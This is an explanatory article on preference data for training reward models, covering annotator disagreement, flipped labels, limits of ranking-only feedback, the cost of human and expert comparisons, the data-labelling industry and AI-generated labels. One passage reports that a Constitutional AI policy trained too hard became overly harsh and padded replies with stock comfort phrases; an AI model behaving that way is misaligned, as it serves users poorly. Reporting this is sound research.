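Researchers also commonly replace several annotators' labels with the majority vote, which hides the disagreement from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 using combined ratings from 1 to 5. The two answers' predicted ratings differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.86 when most called a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the difference was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed. A policy trained on these rewards learns to favor one group's preferences almost as strongly as it learns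 to avoid answers that everyone dislikes.

Training on each annotator's label separately did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate. Its accuracy was about the same as before, but it was better at detecting disagreement, though still far from reliable. Given one pair with strong disagreement and one without, it identified the contested pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

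### Flipping 30 percent of the labels

Reward models lost surprisingly little accuracy when Shen and colleagues flipped 30 percent of their training labels, given how much information noise destroys. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they kept at least 88 percent of their best accuracy. The exceptions were a 7-billion-parameter base model's results on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, at 79 and 85 percent.

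Random flips leave the ranking intact. If a fraction P of the original labels would favor an answer, the fraction after flipping is:

0.7P + 0.3(1 − P) = 0.3 + 0.4P

When P is above one half, the new fraction is too. A reward model with enough data still learns which answer is better, but it learns a smaller probability and so a smaller difference in score.

| Original difference in score | Original probability | Probability after flips | Difference in score after flips |
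|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 69% | 0.81 |

The probability cannot exceed 70 percent after flipping, so no difference in score can exceed 0.85. Large differences shrink the most. An improvement that originally raised the score four times as much as another now raises it only 2.2 times as much. Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss, but reinforcement learning depends on how large the differences are.

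If all rewards shrank by the same factor, a developer could simply multiply them back. But noise compresses large differences more than small ones, so the policy has too little incentive to fix serious faults compared with trivial ones. Shen and colleagues did not train any policies, so their experiment doesn't measure this cost. (In the experiments behind the square-root-logarithm formula, best-of-N still gained from more data when about a third of the labels were noisy.)

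The other condition is enough data. If labels are right 84 percent of the time, flipping 30 percent of them lowers the information in each label from 0.36 bits to 0.05, about 15 percent of the original. A reward model needs at most a quarter of HH-RLHF to come close to its full accuracy, so losing most of the information should do little damage there. This explains why reward models are generally robust to flipped labels, but not why the datasets differ. With three of the four models, the flips did more damage on HH-RLHF than on SafeRLHF, even though SafeRLHF has much less data to spare. Shen and colleagues suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier from the start, which would leave less room for additional noise.

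When a reward model's accuracy falls from 70 to 55 percent, it loses 21 percent of its accuracy but 75 percent of its advantage over guessing, which is right half the time.

One measure, calibration error, improved with noise. It is the average gap between the probabilities a model predicts and how often it is right. For UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30 percent of the labels were flipped, because the original model was overconfident on the test and the noise made it less confident. This doesn't show that noise is beneficial, since a model that gave every answer a 50 percent chance would have no calibration error.

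The experiment's main limitation is that the flips were random, so it provides little evidence about how well a reward model tolerates a bias that annotators share. Random errors cancel out over many pairs, but human errors often follow a pattern. If annotators are wrong on 30 percent of pairs because they overlook mistakes in fluent answers, the reward model will learn to reward fluent mistakes, and more labels from the same people will only reinforce this.

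### Rankings leave out how much better an answer is

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even if a developer had unlimited comparisons, all from one person who never made a mistake, the trained policy could still be much worse than the best one available.

One way to picture a pretrained model is as a collection of strategies for answering, such as solving a problem directly or checking every step. In this picture, post-training teaches the model which strategies to use for which queries, without creating new ones. The model can't choose perfectly because it can't distinguish many of the queries from one another. Each strategy has a utility for each query, a number measuring how useful it is, and the goal is to maximize the average utility. A preference label shows which of two strategies gave the better answer to a query, but not the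 utility of either.

This resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates. Their smallest example has three queries and three strategies. The model can't tell the queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The utilities below are one set of numbers that satisfies their conditions.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
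|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Standard training on comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, according to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite. With three strategies, each gets two points for every query on which it ranks first, one for second place, and none for last. Strategy A wins with 4 points because it comes first on two queries. But strategy C has the highest total utility because it is always nearly as good as the best strategy, though it never ranks first.

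A better voting rule wouldn't solve this. If C were worth 0.1 on every query instead of 0.9, the rankings and comparisons would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the best choice. An algorithm that uses only comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses the same idea for a shorter proof. Two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical even though they want different models. In the paper's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error while the other improves the spelling and style of two other answers. The model with the better style wins two comparisons to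 one.

Both proofs depend on trade-offs between prompts. If a model could treat every prompt separately, it could use the top-ranked strategy for each, and rankings would be enough. Real models do seem to make such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run, and 27 percent of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the overall loss fell.

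### How large the loss can be

Zhao and colleagues also show that, for any pretrained model with m strategies and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there are utilities for which the best policy is better than the trained one by a factor of at least a constant times √m. The result requires the number of possible queries to be far larger than both the number of strategies and the number of ways the model can represent a query internally.

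A simplified version of their proof shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies, the model can't tell queries apart, and the queries are divided into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 ranks first for queries in group 1, strategy 2 for queries in group 2, and so on. The remaining strategies rank in the same order for every query. After training on these rankings, the policy uses each strategy with some probability. At least one of the ten top-ranked strategies must have a probability of at most a tenth. Suppose this is strategy 7.

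The rankings fit a world in which group 7 badly needs its favorite. There, strategy 7 is worth 1 to the queries in group 7 and every other strategy is worth almost nothing. To queries in the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the rankings. The average utility per query is then:

trained policy ≤ 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

always using strategy 7 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

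The best policy is almost six times better. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 50. A model that can partly distinguish queries is harder to defeat, but the full proof shows that enough queries still make it possible to form groups that the model confuses.

This is a worst case, in which the utilities are chosen after the algorithm's choice is fixed, to make it perform badly. It doesn't imply that comparisons perform this badly on ordinary tasks. The formula also can't predict the loss for any particular system, because nobody has counted the strategies in a real model.

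Zhao and colleagues give reasoning as a realistic example. A model that often backtracks to check its work gives longer and messier answers but catches some mistakes. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model acting as the annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Backtracking would then resemble strategy C in being useful overall but likely to lose individual comparisons.

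The experiment supports only half of this argument. Both answers were always correct, so it left out questions that only a model that backtracks would get right. On those questions, an annotator might well prefer a correct answer with backtracking to a wrong direct one. The experiment also used no human annotators.

### Can noise reveal the strength of a preference?

The Bradley-Terry model may make it possible to estimate how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it. If people choose one answer over its alternative 98 percent of the time and another over its alternative only 60 percent of the time, the model gives the first a larger lead in score. Earlier theoretical work showed that comparisons can be enough to find the best policy if the noise in people's choices follows such a rule.

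However, the assumed rule has to match the one annotators follow, and in practice nobody knows which one that is. Zhao and colleagues consider a different rule, in which an annotator chooses each answer with probability proportional to its utility, so an answer with utility 3 wins 75 percent of the time against one with utility 1. The worst-case factor then grows at least in proportion to m instead of √m. Noisy choices provide more information, but the bound is larger because this proof also allows some queries to matter far more than others.

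How often people choose one answer over another also may not show how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum compare two cases, one where the worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake and one where it gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both, so the Bradley-Terry model would give similar score differences to a trivial fix and a vital one. Where people disagree because of taste, a 60 percent majority for one answer doesn't show how much they care.

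Another objection is that most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes it impossible to see how often people would choose each answer. This objection is weaker because a reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs.

### Asking for some numbers

The most promising remedy in the paper by Zhao and colleagues is to collect some numerical scores along with the comparisons. Annotators could flag especially bad answers or state how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. A known result from voting theory shows that, with m strategies, the loss can then stay below a constant factor that doesn't depend on m, using a number of scores that grows only as the square of log m. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 therefore requires four times as many scores.

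A simpler option is to tell annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the three-query example, this would keep A from earning a full win over C for being 0.1 better. But it discards small differences, so Zhao and colleagues recommend it only for tasks with coarse outcomes, such as pass or fail. If developers already know which habits are useful, such as backtracking, they could also instruct annotators to favor them.

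Whitfill and Slocum tested numerical feedback by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements and scaled them to make the amounts comparable across annotators. The annotators estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing an answer. For training, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss so that the difference in implied reward matches the stated amount.

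In their cleanest experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also state which model they preferred overall. Standard DPO favored the model they preferred in 83 percent of 401 cases, and the version with payments did so in 90 percent. Comparisons alone were therefore right most of the time, which is much better than the worst case in the theory. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with payments was right 92 percent of the time and standard DPO was right 33 percent of the time.

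Training a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the real judgements gave more modest results. Both versions favored the preferred answer in about 51 percent of held-out pairs, hardly better than guessing. When each pair was weighted by the stated amount, the version with payments reached 56.7 percent and standard DPO 52.8. On pairs that differed mainly in style, standard DPO did better, by 66.7 to 55.6 percent. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rates were 5.9 and 3.8 percent. No money changed hands in any of these experiments, and people often state a higher price than they would pay.

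## Why good human comparisons are slow and costly to produce

Developers can copy most pretraining text without paying anyone to write it, because people had already written it for other purposes. For each comparison, someone has to read two answers and choose between them, so twice as many comparisons take about twice as much work.

### A stock of text and a flow of judgements

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for training on the same text several times. The paper's 80 percent interval for when developers will have used the whole stock is 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives the same range for the stock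 and concludes that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

In 2022, Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It later moved the date to about 2028, after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections, and that training on the same text several times does little harm.

People can always judge another pair, so comparisons won't run out, but their supply is limited by how fast people work and what they charge. The datasets behind leading language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, largely because developers collected more of what was already on the internet. For comparisons to grow as fast, annotators would have to do 2.7 times as much work each year as the year before, or 143 times as much after five years. Text would have the same problem if people had to write it to order. *AI 'gold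 rush' for chatbot training data* (O'Brien, 2024) reports Epoch AI's view that paying millions of people to write training text is unlikely to be economical.

### What one judgement costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of AI labelling, estimates the price of a human comparison. Google Cloud then charged about $0.11 for people to classify 50 words of text. The estimate assumes 304 words for a comparison of two Reddit summaries, which gives:

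304 × $0.11 / 50 ≈ $0.67

This leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts.

Liu and colleagues report similar costs for their own annotation, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. They employed fewer than 20 annotators, who spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair and completed 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. If the pairs that took 5 minutes paid $0.70, annotators earned $8.40 an hour on them, far less than a doctor or lawyer would accept.

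Simpler labels cost less than comparisons. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at about eight cents each. A comparison costs more mainly because there is more to read, so the price rises with the length of the answers. A 100-word prompt with two 1,000-word answers would cost $4.62 at the Google Cloud rate. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute takes over eight minutes, not counting time spent checking claims.

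The advertised price also understates the cost of usable labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" was singular or plural. They cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some of the answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75, more than the crowdworkers' initial price but less than the price of their usable answers. If comparisons had the same rate of waste, a usable label advertised at $0.67 would cost about $1.50.

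### When the annotator has to be an expert

Crowdworkers can say which of two summaries reads better, but not reliably which of two proofs is correct or which of two drug interactions a patient should worry about. As models improve, more of the useful questions are ones crowdworkers can't reliably judge, because the models already handle the questions that any attentive reader could judge.

Few studies directly compare the prices of expert and crowd labels, and those that do cover tasks other than preference comparisons. In *Calpric* (2020), law students and crowdworkers labelled passages from privacy policies. Both groups produced almost the same number of accepted labels per request, but the law students cost roughly nine times as much per accepted label. The task was simple enough for crowdworkers, so the ratio shows what expert time costs but is little help in judging whether it is worth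 paying for on harder material.

Experts are also scarce. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days, at £0.41 per example with three labels. Students, who received course credit, needed several weeks. Experts spent several hours just refining existing labels, and the paper concludes that having them label a large dataset from scratch would be costly and difficult because so few are available.

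### The price of a million comparisons

Suppose that a developer wants one million comparisons with three labels each, or three million judgements. At $0.67 each, they cost about $2 million.

For experts, the price per comparison has to be estimated from a published hourly rate. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to train AI models. According to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), citing Business Insider, experts in this line of work earn up to $100 an hour. The table applies that rate to judgements of 5 minutes, the longest that Liu and colleagues report, and of 30 minutes, an assumed time for checking a long technical answer.

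| Annotator | Price per label | One million pairs, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, 304 words to read | $0.67 | $2.0 million |
| Crowdworker, 2,100 words to read | $4.62 | $13.9 million |
| Expert at $100 an hour, 5 minutes | $8.33 | $25 million |
| Expert at $100 an hour, 30 minutes | $50.00 | $150 million |

The expert rows include only what the experts receive. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor's contractors get 60 to 70 percent of what customers pay. At that share, customers would pay $36 million to $42 million for work that earns experts $25 million, and $214 million to $250 million for work that earns them $150 million.

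Experts in a narrow topic can be scarce even when enough total hours of work are available. Three million judgements of 5 minutes each take 250,000 hours. Mercor had over 30,000 contractors by February 2026, according to Minfin, so each would have to work about eight hours, or 50 hours if a judgement took 30 minutes. But a tax lawyer can't check a cardiologist's questions, and only a few dozen people may be able to judge a narrow topic.

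A developer who mainly wants to train a reward model may do better by buying single labels on more pairs than by buying three labels per pair. If annotators err independently and are right 84 percent of the time, three labels on one pair carry about 0.71 bits of information about which answer is better, while single labels on three different pairs carry 1.10 bits in total. Repeated labels are worth paying for when the developer needs a clean test set or wants to know where people disagree. AI labels are a cheaper option, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares what a fixed budget buys with human labels and with AI labels.

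In Bai's formula, each doubling of the comparisons adds about one percentage point of accuracy, so at a constant price per comparison, each further point costs twice as much as the one before. Going from 80,000 comparisons to the 16.6 million that the formula requires for 80 percent accuracy would cost $33 million at the crowd rate. With experts who take 5 minutes per judgement, it would cost $413 million in pay alone. The formula was never tested on nearly that many comparisons, and if the gains shrink along the way, the last points would cost even more.

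### Two good answers

As a policy improves, more pairs contain two good answers. The annotator then has to read more closely for a smaller difference.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of the cost. If one answer's hidden score is higher by 1, each annotator prefers it with a probability of 73 percent, and a majority of about 11 independent annotators will pick it 95 percent of the time. If the difference is only 0.2, the probability falls to 55 percent, and reaching the same 95 percent accuracy takes about 270 annotators. At $0.67 per label, the first comparison costs about $7 and the second about $180. The number of labels needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the difference in scores.

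A developer doesn't have to establish which response is better in every pair, since a reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs. But each pair of responses close in quality still adds little evidence. Choosing pairs with a larger difference in quality makes the labels more reliable, though a reward model trained only on these easy choices may not help decide between two good answers from the current policy.

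For some pairs, more labels may not help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that with certain subjective preferences it is often infeasible to tell which answer is better.

### Labels that go out of date

A comparison from last year may be less useful for training a reward model because it concerns two answers that the current policy would no longer generate, whereas a web page from 2015 is still useful for learning to predict text.

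Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. Each batch had to cover answers from the latest chat models, so part of the annotators' work went into keeping the reward model accurate as the chat models changed, rather than making it better than before.

A made-up example shows how ageing limits the value of a dataset. Suppose a team buys 100,000 comparisons a month, and each batch loses half its remaining value every three months. After three years the team has paid for 3.6 million comparisons, but together they are worth only as much as about 485,000 fresh ones. The total never rises above that, however long the team continues. At the crowd price with three labels per pair, the team spends $2.4 million a year to maintain that value.

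Nobody has measured such a half-life, and it surely depends on what the labels record. A preference for correct code over broken code should last longer than a preference between two outdated chat styles. Old comparisons also keep some value. In the first stage of training their reward models, Liu and colleagues used an existing collection that other researchers had assembled from eight sources. The finished models outperformed all the earlier open reward models in their comparison. Comparisons lose the most value when a developer optimizes a policy hard, because the policy then moves furthest from the answers that annotators saw.

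### Who actually made the label

Buyers pay for a person's judgement but receive only the label, which makes fraud possible. An annotator paid per comparison can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice, so the buyer pays the human price for an AI label.

Checking agreement between annotators may not catch this, because people who consult the same chatbot will agree more often than people who think for themselves. Expert work is vulnerable to the same problem. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article about the data industry, repeats unconfirmed reports that some experts have put their names to synthetic data, but gives no figures on how common this is.

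Open voting sites don't have to hire annotators, but anyone can vote, including bots, so the sites have to pay for policing the votes. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained reward models on data from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. They used 155,577 preferences from its users and a separate set of 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as adversarial or as coming from bots. We can't calculate the share of all votes that are manipulated from these numbers, because the second set contains only what Arena detected.

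Strict screening leaves fewer people to compare responses. Liu and colleagues relied on fewer than 20 annotators, and the benchmark *HREF* used only native English speakers with a degree. A small, well-trained group gives more consistent labels, but a reward model trained on those labels learns that group's taste. Liu and colleagues also told their annotators which qualities to look for in each case, and they warn that this may fail to capture minority preferences. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, more users produced a better reward model at equal dataset size.

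### Comparisons that stay with their buyer

Many developers can train on the same web page, but comparisons often belong to whoever paid for them. Several companies may therefore pay for nearly identical judgements without knowing it. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that the InternLM2-Reward models were trained on 2.4 million preference pairs that are not public.

Some suppliers now sell the same data to several customers. The American company Micro1 does this with part of its data, at gross margins of 80 to 90 percent, according to an August 2026 TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. Resale could lower the price for each buyer, but it removes the advantage of having data that competitors lack. Critics in the industry also complain that off-the-shelf data helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones.

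### The human-data industry in 2025 and 2026

Companies that organize this work have grown quickly. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, one of the oldest, at a valuation of about $29 billion. Forbes values its competitor Surge AI at about $24 billion. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports both valuations. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

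| Company | Gross annualized revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | not given | about $29 billion (June 2025) |
| Surge AI | not given | about $24 billion (Forbes estimate) |
| Mercor | $3 billion (November 2026, its chief executive's figure) | $20 billion (November 2026) |
| Handshake | over $1 billion (2026) | not given |
| Micro1 | $500 million (August 2026) | $500 million (September 2025) |

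Mercor's $3 billion in gross annualized revenue is one recent month's sales, $250 million, multiplied by twelve, and it includes the money that goes to contractors. According to a financial document that The Information obtained, Mercor's revenue for the whole first half of 2026 was only $614 million, and about two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarizes The Information's report in Chinese.

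Companies have been able to buy more human work by spending more. Mercor paid contractors over $1.5 million a day in February 2026, according to Minfin, and over $4 million a day by July, according to Outlook Business. Demand is also spreading beyond the United States. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, and that UniPat, a Chinese company less than a year old, was discussing an investment of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

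Mercor's customers are paying for expensive hours spent on other tasks, so this growth does not show that preference data is growing. At the crowd price with three labels per pair, $250 million would buy about 124 million comparisons every month, more than forty times the whole Llama 2 collection. Nothing in these reports suggests that customers are buying comparisons on that scale.

According to Huxiu, suppliers used to label text and images, but model developers now want tasks, simulated environments where a model can attempt them, and programs that verify the result. A record of a user's steps through a piece of software can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440. A complete record of someone doing a job at work can sell for around 10,000 yuan, or about $1,500, which is more than two thousand times the price of a crowdsourced comparison.

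Mercor has moved in the same direction. It says it will use its new money to help train and test AI agents on professional tasks, and in July 2026 it announced its purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments. According to 茄子's article, some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some settings. The article also describes Surge AI as a specialist in high-quality human feedback and expert preferences, so that business has not disappeared. But the sales figures don't separate comparisons from everything else, so the industry's total can't show whether developers are buying more comparisons than they did three years ago.

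Buyers have also become more careful. Huxiu reports that model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, test it by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. This is sensible given evidence that adding unchecked pairs often brings no improvement, but it makes selling harder for suppliers who compete on volume.

The supply is also fragile because Mercor and its customers depend on each other. About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of AI models, so a few customers could cut its sales sharply by taking the work in-house. After a security breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely.

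### Whether a small supply matters

None of this proves that human comparisons hold back progress, because developers may need only a small number of them.

Liu and colleagues found that a small share of human-verified pairs produced most of their improvement. Wang and colleagues got better results on objective tests by training on forum votes and then 7,000 comparisons than by training on 100,000 comparisons without the forum votes. Reasoning training needs even less human input. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained to solve problems step by step, learned from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, from which the training process generated trillions of tokens of new data.

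The prices are also modest for a large company. *AI in 2030* projects that developing a single leading model will cost billions of dollars by the end of the decade, and $2 million for a million crowd comparisons would be a tiny share of that. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that the top laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, but said it would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. According to Inc. Russia, some researchers now think spending on data could one day match spending on computing, though this forecast was made in a booming market.

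However, low spending is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers may buy few comparisons because they have enough, or because another million of the same kind would add too little to justify the price. In the second case, better comparisons could still be valuable.

The small datasets also took a lot of work that their final size doesn't show. Human labeling took Liu and colleagues nine months, and automatic curation alone did not give them satisfactory results. The 7,000 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from trained annotators following strict guidelines, and the forum stage used 15 million pairs that volunteers had already voted on. A small dataset is enough only if someone has chosen and judged its contents well, which takes time and expertise.

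The argument from reasoning training is strong where a program can check the answer. For style and tone, developers still have to ask people, and Wang and colleagues found that millions more forum votes made no difference there. *AI in 2030* suggests, more speculatively, that specialist data will become more valuable to the extent that synthetic data can't supply style and tone.

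## Comparisons labelled by AI models

A language model can do an annotator's job by reading a prompt and two answers and choosing one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), estimated that a comparison of two summaries costs $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from an AI model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the method as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Developers can buy almost any number of AI labels, so the value of the labels depends on how closely the two probabilities match and whether the differences shrink as labels accumulate.

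### How a model labels a pair

In the Google study, the judge (the model that does the labelling) received instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, then a Reddit post with two summaries, and finally a line that broke off where the number of the preferred summary belonged. The researchers read off the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, for example, become 0.6 and 0.4. A reward model learns from this soft label by minimizing:

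−0.6 log σ(r(first) − r(second)) − 0.4 log σ(r(second) − r(first))

If the label gives the first summary 0.6 and the second 0.4, the loss is lowest when the first summary's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on a label that only named a winner would keep pushing the two scores apart.

The order of the answers affects which one an AI model chooses. In one study, three versions of Google's PaLM 2 judged each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model that chooses the same position both times has chosen a different summary each time.

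| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen both times |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% |

When swapping the order of two summaries changed which one a judge preferred, the largest judge chose the first position 94 percent of the time, while the smaller two nearly always chose the second. The remedy is to average the results from both orders. If a judge gives a summary an 80 percent chance of being the better one when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the label becomes 65 percent.

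The researchers measured the 78 percent agreement only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, which makes the judge's task easier. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to the slightly lower rate, 73 to 77 percent, at which people agree with each other on such summaries.

With short instructions, asking the judge to explain its view before choosing raised agreement on summaries from 76.1 to 77.5 percent. Solved examples didn't help, and adding eight of them to detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent.

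Developers can also tell the judge what to value. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each comparison. One was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers had the impression that the reward model behaved more robustly than with a single principle. When the judge reasoned first, it usually settled on one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. The researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 percent, which made the trained model's answers less extreme. With the loss above, a label of 60 percent corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41, so no comparison could teach the reward model a strong preference.

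Another option is to sample several judgements of the same pair and average them, but this lowered agreement in the Google study. With 16 sampled explanations, agreement was 72.8 to 76.2 percent, depending on the amount of randomness, compared with 78.0 percent for a single explanation written without randomness. Four samples did about as well as 16. The researchers suspect that random sampling produces worse explanations.

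### Early results

Anthropic's researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both. However, the test favored the AI labels. Anthropic had collected the human harmlessness labels by asking only for the more harmless reply, which rewarded evasive answers, but it told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer replies that engaged with the question. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases of comfort to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

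The Google researchers compared the two kinds of label more directly. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then used each reward model to train a policy.

| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |
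| People prefer the policy to the starting model, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| People prefer the policy to the starting model, helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Policy's replies that people rate harmless | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less well than those trained on human labels, but the policies trained with them did about as well on two tasks and better on the third. This is another case where reward model accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. Even when the AI judge was no larger than the policy, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68 percent of the time.

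*UltraFeedback* (2023) used AI labelling on a larger scale. GPT-4 scored 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions, rating each answer separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four answers to the same instruction form up to six pairs, so the scores yielded 340,025 comparisons.

### What a fixed budget buys

The main advantage of AI labels is their low price. The Google researchers did not account for this because they compared equal numbers of human and AI labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared equal spending instead. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpfulness and summarization.

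The human helpfulness data came from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines; Anthropic's HH-RLHF; and SHP, the Stanford collection of Reddit posts. For summarization, the researchers used the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter chat model took on random personas and wrote both the users' messages and two candidate answers. Qwen-3-32B then judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority judgment became the label.

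| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human pair | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Price of a synthetic pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Human pairs for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |
| Synthetic pairs for $1,000 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |

The human price is an estimate based on an earlier Anthropic project, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The results change little at any price between $1.00 and $1.60. Judging accounts for about 99 percent of the synthetic price. A helpfulness pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent with one judging vote instead of 32.

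The researchers tested both kinds of data at $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. They also tested human data at $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs. At each budget, they fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to the pairs. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred answers from the human datasets. The win rate is the share of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's answer.

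Synthetic data produced most of its gains in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo's fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at $1,000. HelpSteer3 had little effect on any model up to $1,000. At $13,000, it outperformed the best synthetic data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

Human data thus caught up at $13,000, which is 13 times the largest synthetic budget and about 30 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well. It could have caught up at a smaller budget, because the researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000.

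On summarization, human data never caught up. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first $100, and Llama's win rate reached 72 percent, compared with 59 percent for $13,000 of human data. Small amounts of human data actually made Qwen worse:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
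| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A few hundred dollars of synthetic data gave Qwen a higher win rate than any of these.

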